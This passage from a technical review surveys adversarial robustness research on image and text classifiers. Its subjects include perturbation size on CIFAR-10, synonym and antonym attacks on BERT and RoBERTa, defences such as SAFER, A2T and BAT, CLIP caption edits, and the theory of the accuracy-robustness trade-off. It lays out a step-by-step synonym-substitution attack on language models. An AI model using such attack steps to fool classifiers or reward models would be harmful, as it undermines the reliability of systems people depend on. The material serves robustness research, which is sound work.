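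On photos, researchers usually train with much smaller radii, such as the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that changes this small sometimes alter an image's correct label, though researchers generally assume they don't.

Their best model classified 73.7% of the 10,000 test images correctly under a strong attack of this size. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that it got wrong. The researchers counted an image as still fitting its original label if at least two of the four raters gave that label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their label. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked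 test set would be about 90%.

In 39% of the 727, most of the raters gave the same "wrong" answer as the model. The attack had made a horse, for example, look like something else, and the model reacted as a person would. The benchmark counts this as oversensitivity, so it penalises some correct reactions. This is distance-oracle misalignment at the standard radius, but it doesn't show that the model ignores real changes. Training has the same flaw if its attacks also produce such images, and Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that they do. Three raters from the research team are too few for a precise estimate. CIFAR-10 photos are small and blurry even before they are attacked, but this doesn't explain the result, because the raters scored 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the originals.

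Evidence from ImageNet is mixed. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) changed a photo of one object, such as a goose, step by step towards a photo of another, such as a terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that would affect the model's confidence in "goose", and made a small correction if that confidence fell. With an ordinary ResNet-50, this produced images that people would take for the terrier but the model still classified as a goose.

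They compared two ordinary models with versions adversarially trained at a radius of 4/255. In the table, "distance from target" is a learned measure of how different the final image looks from the target photo, so a larger distance means a smaller blind spot. "Confidence in between" is the model's average confidence in the original class over blends of the starting photo and two of the final images.

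| Model | Distance from target | Confidence, starting photo | Confidence in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

In the last column, adversarial training makes undersensitivity worse only for the ResNet, though Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from it that adversarial training does so in general. For DeiT-S, a vision transformer, confidence on the images in between fell roughly in line with confidence on the starting photo. The distance from the target is a better test because the final images have a clear label, while it is unclear what a model should answer for a blend of a goose and two other objects. By that measure, adversarial training shrank the blind spots of both models.

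This doesn't contradict the MNIST results, because the edits there could be any size. Adversarial training may help a model notice that a goose has become a terrier while still teaching it to ignore label-changing edits within its training radius. Tramèr and colleagues mention a similar result from Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to give two different objects nearly the same final-layer outputs in a robust model. This is easy in ordinary models, as the invertible network showed.

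If the conflict comes from training a model to ignore changes it should notice, relaxing that demand should help. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation radius of 16/255, at which some attacks visibly alter the object and others don't. They point out that the perturbation size that changes the correct label differs from photo to photo and is smaller for low-contrast photos.

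Late in training, their method alternates between two kinds of attack. The first searches for changes that fool the model but look small by the same learned measure of visual difference, and the method trains the model to keep its answer. The second allows any change within the radius, and the method trains the model towards a mixture of its answers on the original photo and on a more heavily altered version, so its answer may shift partway. The researchers use the model's own answer in place of a person's because attacks on a robust model tend to produce images that look like the new class.

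With a large network, accuracy on unaltered photos was 85.3%, almost the same as with AWP, a leading earlier method. Accuracy under attack rose from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255, and from 30.9% to 35.3% at 16/255 against attacks that mostly preserve the label. Allowing some sensitivity therefore didn't make the model easier to attack, as it would have under a strict trade-off.

Most of that gain probably comes from other parts of the method. When Addepalli and colleagues removed only the mixed target from a smaller network, accuracy fell by about one point on unaltered photos and by 0.8 points under attack at 8/255. At 16/255, accuracy hardly changed or rose slightly. They didn't test the model on altered photos labelled by people, so it isn't known whether the model recognises real changes better than AWP does.

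## Synonym attacks and antonym attacks on the same models

Tramèr and colleagues needed people to label every edited digit. Text is easier to edit automatically because word lists supply synonyms and antonyms. Chen and colleagues used such lists to measure oversensitivity and undersensitivity in the same BERT and RoBERTa models. They tested whether training a model on synonym substitutions makes it miss antonym substitutions, as distance-oracle misalignment predicts, and then trained models on both.

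### The two attacks

The synonym attack works as follows.

1. For each word, list the nearest neighbours in GloVe with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
2. Rank the words by how much they matter to the model's prediction.
3. Starting with the most important word, swap in listed neighbours that have the same part of speech and keep the sentence's meaning similar according to an automatic measure. There is no limit on the number of words replaced.
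4. Count a success if the model's answer changes.

The antonym attack replaces a single word with an antonym from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. On QQP, Chen and colleagues attacked only pairs of duplicate questions, because an antonym is unlikely to turn two different questions into duplicates.

The antonym attack tests whether the model changes its answer, not whether the new answer is right. If an antonym turns an entailment into a contradiction and the model answers "neutral", the attack has failed even though the model is wrong. This can't happen on QQP, which has only two labels.

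### Training on synonyms alone

Chen and colleagues tested two existing defences that train a model to keep its answer after synonym swaps. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) randomly replaced words in the training texts with close neighbours and kept the original labels.

SAFER can also guarantee a prediction. It runs the classifier on many random versions of a text and returns the most common answer. If the winning label's share of these votes exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2q, no combination of listed synonyms can change the result. Each word's replacement list overlaps to some degree with the lists of its synonyms, and q is one minus the product of the smallest overlap for each word. For a five-word text with an overlap of 95% for every word, q = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, so the winner needs a lead of about 45 percentage points.

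On IMDb, an attack cut an ordinary BERT model's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%, while SAFER guaranteed correct answers for 87.35% of reviews. Like the guarantee for MNIST, this one covers only whether the model's answer stays the same and does not establish that it should.

The other defence searches for swaps that cause errors. Yoo and Qi (2021) call it A2T, for "Attacking to Training", in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. The model first trains for one ordinary pass through the data. Before each further pass, A2T attacks the current model until the successful edits amount to 20% of the training set. The model then trains on the original and edited texts together, with the original labels.

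The table shows results for BERT on MNLI. The last two rows are versions of Chen and colleagues' method. Lower attack success is better.

| Training | Accuracy | Antonym attack success | Synonym attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 84.01 | 57.48 | 36.63 |
| A2T | 84.44 | 56.51 | 21.67 |
| SAFER | 83.81 | 63.33 | 10.61 |
| BAT-Pairwise | 84.03 | 35.47 | 26.70 |
| BAT-Triplet | 84.66 | 34.25 | 25.70 |

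SAFER cut synonym attack success by 26 points and raised antonym attack success by 6. The next table gives antonym, then synonym, attack success for RoBERTa and for QQP.

| Training | RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, QQP | RoBERTa, QQP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 55.86 / 30.86 | 44.94 / 21.16 | 40.52 / 18.90 |
| A2T | 56.84 / 19.78 | 36.27 / 14.71 | 42.42 / 13.04 |
| SAFER | 67.15 / 10.00 | 50.10 / 4.83 | 46.07 / 4.87 |
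| BAT-Triplet | 33.02 / 27.54 | 16.24 / 15.73 | 13.02 / 16.89 |

SAFER made antonym attacks more successful in all of these settings. It also did so for BERT on SNLI, by 2 points, and on MRPC, another paraphrase dataset, by 9 points. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects. This is consistent evidence that a lot of synonym training makes models less sensitive to antonyms. Training time may be a confound, because the SAFER models trained for 15 passes through the data and Chen and colleagues don't say how long the ordinary models trained.

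A2T doesn't show the same drawback. For BERT on QQP, it lowered antonym attack success by nearly nine points and synonym attack success by six. In the other three settings, it lowered synonym attack success by 6 to 15 points, while antonym attack success changed by at most two points in either direction. These figures seem to come from single runs, but they are evidence against a strict trade-off between robustness to synonym attacks and robustness to antonym attacks.

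Several differences between the two defences could explain this. A2T edits fewer examples, keeps the unedited ones in training and rejects swaps that change the meaning too much by its own measure. SAFER also has an advantage in the synonym column, because Chen and colleagues took the swaps for both the attack and SAFER's training from the same lists.

The harm from SAFER also depended on how the attack changed the meaning. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER made the attack more successful on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI. If SAFER had made models less sensitive to meaning in general, the attack should have become more successful on both. They also tried toxicity detection, where they added toxic words to change the correct label. They dropped this task because the attack succeeded almost every time, which made it impossible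 to see a trade-off.

### Pulling synonyms closer and pushing antonyms away

Chen and colleagues blame the trade-off on the model's internal representations, in which a sentence can lie closer to its antonym version than to its synonym version. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLINE*, had already found this pattern in BERT. They made 9,626 triples from film reviews, each containing an original sentence, a version with one word replaced by a WordNet synonym, and a version with one word replaced by an antonym. When they averaged BERT's word vectors to represent each sentence, the synonym version was closer to the original in only 45% of triples even in the best layer, which is worse than chance.

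Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT) tries to correct these distances. For each training text x, it makes a synonym version s and an antonym version a, without checking whether either fools the model. It then adds one of two terms to the ordinary loss on x. The pairwise term is

α · d(x, s) + β · max(0, m − d(x, a)),

and the triplet term is

max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a)),

where d is the distance between two representations, m is a margin, and α and β are weights. (The paper gives cosine similarity as the distance, but the formulas need a number that is small for similar texts, such as one minus the similarity.) The triplet term falls to zero once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version is by at least m.

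Suppose x is "There are animals outdoors", s says "outside" and a says "indoors". With invented distances, the triplet term changes like this:

| Stage | Distance to "outside" | Distance to "indoors" | Loss, m = 0.3 | Loss, m = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| After training | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

The model learns nothing more from this example with the smaller margin. With m = 1, which worked best, it keeps moving "outside" closer and "indoors" farther away until "outside" is at distance 0 and "indoors" is at distance 1.

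When all distances lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 1 also turns the triplet term into d(x, s) + 1 − d(x, a), which is the pairwise term with α and β both set to 1. The triplet version's somewhat better results against antonyms therefore probably come from the choice of weights, or from chance, rather than from comparing three texts at once.

Both versions made both attacks less successful than normal training did. For BERT on MNLI, BAT-Triplet lowered antonym attack success by 23 points and synonym attack success by 11, with no loss of accuracy. On QQP, it cut antonym attack success by about two-thirds, but the success of synonym attacks on RoBERTa fell by only two points.

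BAT shows that a model can become better at resisting both synonym and antonym attacks, so there is no strict trade-off between them. It doesn't show that learning to notice antonyms protects against synonym attacks, because BAT also trains on synonyms. BAT resists synonym attacks less well than SAFER, but this is equally hard to interpret because their training differs in several ways. SAFER trains the classifier to label heavily edited text correctly, while BAT uses edited text only to adjust distances and applies its classification loss to unedited text. BAT was also trained for only two or three passes through the data.

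The most direct evidence comes from varying one weight in the pairwise term while holding the other fixed. Raising α, the weight on synonym pairs, made antonym attacks more successful, and raising β, the weight on antonym pairs, made synonym attacks slightly more successful. So more sensitivity training increased oversensitivity, contrary to what the shortcut account predicts. But the effect was small, and the main results include no model trained on antonym pairs alone.

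The paper's only evidence on new kinds of text comes from MNLI's mismatched genres. BAT-Triplet changed accuracy there from 84.28% to 84.99% for BERT and from 87.49% to 87.19% for RoBERTa. BERT's gain is hard to distinguish from variation between runs, and the mismatched set is an easy OOD test. The protection against attacks carried over to these genres, where BERT's antonym attack success fell from 58.59% to 34.55% and its synonym attack success from 41.15% to 29.02%. But the attacks used the same word lists as before, so these results don't show whether the protection extends to new edits.

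### Antonyms that leave the answer unchanged

The antonym results also depend on how often substituting an antonym changes the correct label. Chen and colleagues say it changes the meaning most of the time, but they report no human check, and only about half of Welbl and colleagues' part-of-speech swaps were valid.

Even a perfect model would have an antonym attack success rate above zero, because a search for swaps that leave the model's answer unchanged also tends to find swaps that don't affect the correct answer. If a sentence pair has one irrelevant adjective with an antonym, a perfect model would keep its answer after that swap, and the attack would count as a success.

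Antonym edits that don't change the correct label could distort the comparison between models as well as the overall level of measured undersensitivity. SAFER may have taught the model to correctly keep its answer on these examples, which would look like greater undersensitivity. BAT may have taught the model to change its answer whenever an antonym appears, which would look like an improvement. Testing on antonym-edited pairs labelled by people would reveal both problems, whereas measuring accuracy on unedited text wouldn't reveal either.

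Wang and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by testing on hand-edited contrast sets. They used FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that slightly shifts word vectors instead of replacing words. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after FreeLB training. The synonym edits come from TextFooler.

| Model and dataset | Synonym edits | Label-changing edits by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, IMDb | 88.7 / 91.9 | 89.8 / 87.7 |
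| BERT, SNLI | 48.6 / 56.1 | 73.0 / 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 93.9 / 95.2 | 93.0 / 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 55.1 / 58.1 | 75.2 / 74.6 |

All four comparisons show a trade-off, so bad antonym labels probably don't fully explain Chen and colleagues' result. The losses of 0.4 to 2.1 points are much smaller than the rise in antonym attack success under SAFER, although the defences differ and a fixed test set is a weaker test than an attack that searches for errors.

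CLINE, the method that followed from this test, resembles BAT but trains the model before it learns any particular task. Wang and colleagues continued RoBERTa's pre-training on books and Wikipedia. They replaced about 40% of the words in one copy of each text with synonyms and related forms, and about 20% in another copy with antonyms and random words. The model learned to identify the replaced words, and to make its representation of the original closer to that of the first copy than to that of the second.

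Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on four contrast sets and 0.5 points on four sets of synonym edits. Most of the gain on contrast sets came from the antonym copies. On PERSPECTRUM, a dataset about whether a statement supports a claim, consistency (getting both versions right) rose from 65.0% to 72.2%, but only to 65.9% when random sentences replaced the antonym copies. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat that comparison on synonym edits, so it is unclear for CLINE, as for BAT, whether the antonym copies helped or hurt there.

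### Captions with one kind of edit or both

An experiment on image captions comes closer to an answer, because it includes models trained on each kind of edit alone. CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image, but it often fails to detect when a small edit makes the caption wrong. Other researchers had tried to fix this by training CLIP on wrong captions. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models still score a correct rewording above a wrong caption. For an image of brown grass, "chestnut grass" should score higher than "blue grass".

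In this study, CLIP was trained on 591,753 captions, plus one label-changing edit and one label-preserving edit of each. The table covers 27,443 test captions, each with one word or phrase changed. Its last column is calculated from the other three. DAC-LLM is an earlier model trained on wrong captions and on extra captions written by a language model.

| Training | Original beats wrong caption | Original and synonym both beat it | Only one of the two beats it | Synonym beats it |
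| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (CLIP) | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 55.2 |
| Label-preserving edits only | 58.5 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 56.9 |
| Label-changing edits only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 58.5 |
| Both kinds | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 63.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 50.3 |

DAC-LLM's results fit the trade-off account well. It nearly always scored the original caption above the wrong one, but it scored the synonym caption above the wrong one only about half the time, which is chance. On average, it scored synonym captions slightly lower than wrong ones (0.131 against 0.134). Kamath and colleagues argue that when every edit in training makes a caption wrong, a model can succeed by giving low scores to any caption that looks edited. Models trained to reject scrambled text can use the same shortcut.

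Kamath and colleagues' own models support a milder conclusion. Training on label-changing edits alone raised the share of synonym captions that beat the wrong caption from 55.2% to 58.5%. By the same calculation, the share rose from 60.4% to 71.8% for captions with two phrases swapped. Some of these gains may come from the additional training on ordinary captions, but sensitivity training didn't have to make the model worse at recognising a correct rewording. Kamath and colleagues measure oversensitivity by how often only one of the two correct captions beats the wrong one. It rose in 10 of 14 comparisons for seven earlier models, which is less uniform than their summary suggests.

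Adding label-preserving edits then further improved results on replaced words, but lowered results on the original captions by about five points. Once training included both kinds of edit, their relative weight hardly mattered. Quadrupling the weight on label-changing edits raised the share of images where only one correct caption won from 16.6% to 16.9%. This resembles the small drop in performance that Chen and colleagues saw when they raised the weight on antonym pairs.

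However, a model trained on both kinds of word replacement but not on phrase swaps was more oversensitive to swaps than CLIP without this training (26.5% against 21.7%).

In *Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Paraphrasing and Negation* (2025), Ngan and colleagues trained a CLIP-like model on triples of original, paraphrased and negated captions written by a language model. It did better than CLIP on every zero-shot image-classification task they tried. The result is encouraging for generalisation, but it doesn't separate the effect of negation from that of paraphrasing.

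### Choosing edits for the task

All these methods require knowing which edits preserve the label, which depends on the task. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) pulls the representation of "I will probably go to school" towards that of "I will go to school" and pushes that of "I will not go to school" away. This is reasonable for measuring similarity, but in NLI "I will probably go" does not entail "I will go", so a model that learned to ignore the hedge would make mistakes.

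*Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can change the label if it alters a name, quantity, date or negation. Its method also filters out some of the most similar pairs with opposite labels, because those labels may be wrong. BAT has no such filter. Another continuing problem is testing on the same edits used in training. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) uses the same five rules, including antonym swaps and negation, for training and testing, and discloses this.

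In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) taught reward models invariance without rewriting any answers. Reward models score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. A reward model that favours long or neatly formatted answers will teach the language model to produce them. For sensitivity training, the researchers had another language model make answers better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. For invariance training, they paired two existing answers with an unrelated question and trained the reward model to score them equally. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so differences in length or style should not affect the score.

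On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% for a model built on Gemma-2-9B. reWordBench applies 23 kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. The new model beat models trained with the standard method and with an earlier augmentation method on 21 of them, although its training included none of these changes.

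That is better evidence of transfer than BAT provides, but much of the gain reflects a general rise in accuracy. When a weaker model wrote the edits, accuracy rose 7.9 points on reworded pairs and 4.5 points on unchanged ones. Adding any of the invariance methods the researchers tried, including paraphrases, worked better on both benchmarks than training only on the better and worse answers.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward model to choose the best of several answers to harmful requests. Fewer harmful answers got through than with the other reward models, and the rate of refusals on harmless requests was similar. The requests came from a fixed test set, so an attacker who searched for weaknesses in this reward model might get more harmful answers through.

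## What invariance training does to accuracy, new domains and attacks

If invariance training would have produced the same gain as sensitivity training, the gain is weak evidence that sensitivity helps. Bae and colleagues' sentiment results raised that possibility, because small random changes that kept the label helped more than human edits that flipped it. Invariance training has been studied for longer, and much of the research is about whether a model that learns to ignore small changes becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs.

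*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to attack. Its fitted formula implies that the change needed to fool a model roughly halves as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The paper suggests that telling dog breeds apart takes extra sensitivity, which also lets smaller disturbances change the answer. Sensitivity training could cause oversensitivity in the same way, although the 18 models differ in more than accuracy.

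### When the best evidence is easy to disturb

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features, it looks like this:

y = +1 or −1 with equal probability,

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise,

x₂, …, x₁₀₀₀₁ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

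A single weak feature matches the sign of the label y only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it matches the sign 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, while x₁ hardly changes.

| What the model uses | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
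| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| x₁ alone | 95% | 95% |

Combining the features more cleverly can't avoid the problem. After the attack, the weak features look as they would if the label were the opposite one. An attacked input with a correct x₁ therefore looks like an ordinary input from the other class with a wrong x₁, and the model has to give both the same answer, which is right for only one of them. Attacked inputs with a correct x₁ make up 95% of the attacked data, but their look-alikes make up only 5% of the ordinary data. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy lost can therefore add at most 95/5 = 19 points of accuracy under attack. The possible gain per point is much smaller for the other attacked inputs. A model with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one with 96% at most 76%.

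The limit comes from the task itself, so more training data wouldn't remove it. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training data was scarce, mainly on MNIST, but reduced it when data was plentiful.

### Two parts of the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts:

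robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some change within the attack radius ε.

This equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply that lowering one part raises the other. To show that the two parts can conflict, Zhang and colleagues spread inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and divide them into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always push an input into the next stripe. A classifier that labels every input "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures.

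But pushing an input into the next stripe also changes its correct label, so the perfect classifier is right to change its answer. Robust error still counts the change as a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues described this problem as distance-oracle misalignment. The example is therefore better evidence that ε is too large than that accuracy conflicts with robustness to harmless changes.

The training method based on this split, TRADES, minimises

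L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where L is the loss, β is a weight, and the maximum is over all x′ within ε of x. The second term doesn't use the correct label. It only pulls the model's answer on the attacked image towards its answer on the original. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that it does so even when the answer on the original is wrong.

The trade-off appears in practice as β increases. The table gives accuracy under attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST.

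| β | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose by 24 points, but ordinary accuracy fell by nearly ten. On MNIST, ordinary accuracy fell by a quarter of a point.

### Classes that lie far apart

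In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real image classes don't overlap the way the classes in these examples do. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images from different classes, after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
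| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is provably perfectly accurate even when an attacker changes every input by less than r. This classifier picks the class with the nearest possible member. The changed input is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still picks the right one. The result does not apply to the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, because the normal distributions in that task overlap. The trade-off in their task also requires an attack large enough to swap the distributions' means.

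One weakness of the argument is that the distance between images in a dataset can overstate the distance to the nearest image with a different correct label. MNIST's classes are 0.737 apart, which would allow a perfect classifier for changes of up to about 0.37. But Tramèr and colleagues turned some digits into others with changes of 0.3, and the classifier from the proof would still give these their original labels. The usual MNIST attack size of 0.1 is less likely to change the correct label. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks of the usual size made some photos no longer fit their labels.

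The proof also doesn't show how to train such a classifier. With ordinary adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 model correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% for standard training. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off, partly because what the models learn about attacked images doesn't generalise.

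One attempt to reduce this gap used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES model's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. On CIFAR-10, it helped TRADES less, and with ordinary adversarial training it improved accuracy only on unaltered images. Better training can therefore weaken the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but dropout didn't remove it.

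*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) explains how a robust classifier can exist and training can still fail to find it. Its construction for a training set of 1,000 examples has 17 features. Sixteen are +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last feature is tiny but always has the same sign as the label.

A model that uses the last feature is always right unless an attacker sets that feature to zero. To resist the attack, the model must use the other 16 features, which have 65,536 possible combinations. The training data includes labels for at most 1,000 of these combinations, and the labels of the rest follow no pattern. No learning method can average more than about 51% accuracy under attack, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

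Real images have far more structure than this, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the problem in them. Robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose reliably with more training data. Low-variance directions in CIFAR-10 were enough for good accuracy on unattacked images, but small attacks could override them. These directions resemble the weak features of the earlier example, though in CIFAR-10 other, robust features may still be enough to identify the object.

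### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent theoretical work is mostly about when the trade-off occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result from Tsipras and colleagues as holding for some data distributions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, adversarial training does not reduce the accuracy of a simple kind of transformer in some settings and reduces it by a fixed amount in others.

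In the simplified setting of *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adding hard training examples raises accuracy on hard test examples when they are unaltered but lowers it when they are attacked. The useful feature in these examples is smaller than the change an attacker can make, so a model that learns to use it becomes easier to fool. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's explanation that robust classification needs a more complex model, so a model that is too simple loses accuracy.

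*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness to attacks as hard to handle. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares recent methods on CIFAR-10 using a small network. Its own method scored 82.8% on unaltered photos and 50.7% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Training a competing method against larger image changes raised its AutoAttack score by only 0.4 points and lowered its score on unaltered photos by 3.2 points.

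Limiting which parts of a network learn from attacks can also reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, started from a network trained on ordinary images and adversarially retrained one group of layers at a time. Retraining only the early layers hurt accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images, while retraining later layers did less harm. Their method, which updates only selected weights, balanced the two accuracies better than TRADES. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that training methods cause at least part of the trade-off.

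### Corrupting text and repairing it

All of this concerns accuracy on images like those in training. Invariance training might still help on data from new sources, where the model can't rely on every detail it learned.

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, use corruption to create new, readable training texts:

1. Select a share of the words in a training text. Hide 80% of them, replace 10% with random words and leave 10% unchanged.
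2. Have a pre-trained language model predict a word for each selected position.
3. Give the repaired text its original label, or the label predicted by a model trained on the original data.
4. Make five such texts for each original and train a new model on all of them.

They trained models on one genre or source at a time and tested them on the others. Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), one of the methods they compared, randomly replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words, without repairing the resulting text. The table shows out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

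| Task and model | Original data | With EDA | With SSMBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, recurrent network | 66.2 | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Sentiment, convolutional network | 67.6 | 65.7 | 68.3 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 80.6 | 80.3 | 82.4 |
| ANLI, RoBERTa | 43.8 | 42.8 | 43.8 |

Repaired text helped on three of the four rows, while EDA hurt on all four. The sentiment networks had no pre-training, so they may have gained only because the repaired text reflects what RoBERTa, the model that repaired it, had already learned. That explanation is weaker for MNLI, where the trained model was also a RoBERTa. On ANLI, accuracy on the round used for training rose from 42.5% to 48.5%, but accuracy on the other rounds stayed the same.

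The best amount of corruption depends on the task. Ng and colleagues varied it for a convolutional network trained on Amazon reviews of baby clothing. OOD accuracy peaked when they selected 45% of the words for corruption, but even at 95% the network was more accurate than without the extra data. A text with nearly all its words replaced is unlikely to keep its original meaning or star rating. But an earlier model relabelled each repaired text, so the training didn't necessarily teach the network to give it the same answer as the original.

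On NLI, heavy corruption made models worse than the baseline. Ng and colleagues call NLI less sensitive to noise than sentiment analysis in one passage and more sensitive in another. The second description fits this result and how easily changing a single word can flip an NLI label. They didn't attack any of their models, so these results cover only new domains.

### Adversarial training on new domains

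*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help with some new data. Suppose every new input is a training-like input moved by a distance of at most r. If a model's loss is low on training-like inputs and hardly changes when they move that far, its loss on the new data will also be low. The proof formalises this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution have to move to form another.

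The bound from Yi and colleagues is useful only for data close to the training data. They acknowledge that it becomes meaningless for a dataset such as ImageNet-R, where a photo and a cartoon of the same object differ in most pixels.

The image experiments used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, either normally or with attacks limited by ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. The text experiments used BERT, fine-tuned with small shifts to its word vectors, as in FreeLB. All figures are accuracies, and those for damaged photos are at the highest severity.

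| Test | Standard | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, average of 15 kinds of damage | 57.8 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Gaussian noise only | 34.8 | 70.4 | 80.2 |
| Fog only | 67.0 | 51.1 | 41.0 |
| Altered contrast only | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.1 |
| Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
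| Trained on MNLI phone calls, tested on letters | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Trained on MNLI phone calls, tested on face-to-face talk | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

The average gain on damaged photos is large, but accuracy falls by 16 to 26 points on fog and contrast. Yi and colleagues suspect this happens because these kinds of damage rescale the attacker's changes. Another possible reason is that fog makes the differences between objects fainter, and the model has learned to ignore faint differences. Increasing the attack radius in training first raised average accuracy on damaged photos and then lowered it.

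On ImageNet-C, the reported improvement was even larger, from 15.0% to 36.3% with ℓ2 training. But most of that improvement may reflect a weak baseline, since Kim and colleagues' standard model averaged 34.1% on the same benchmark.

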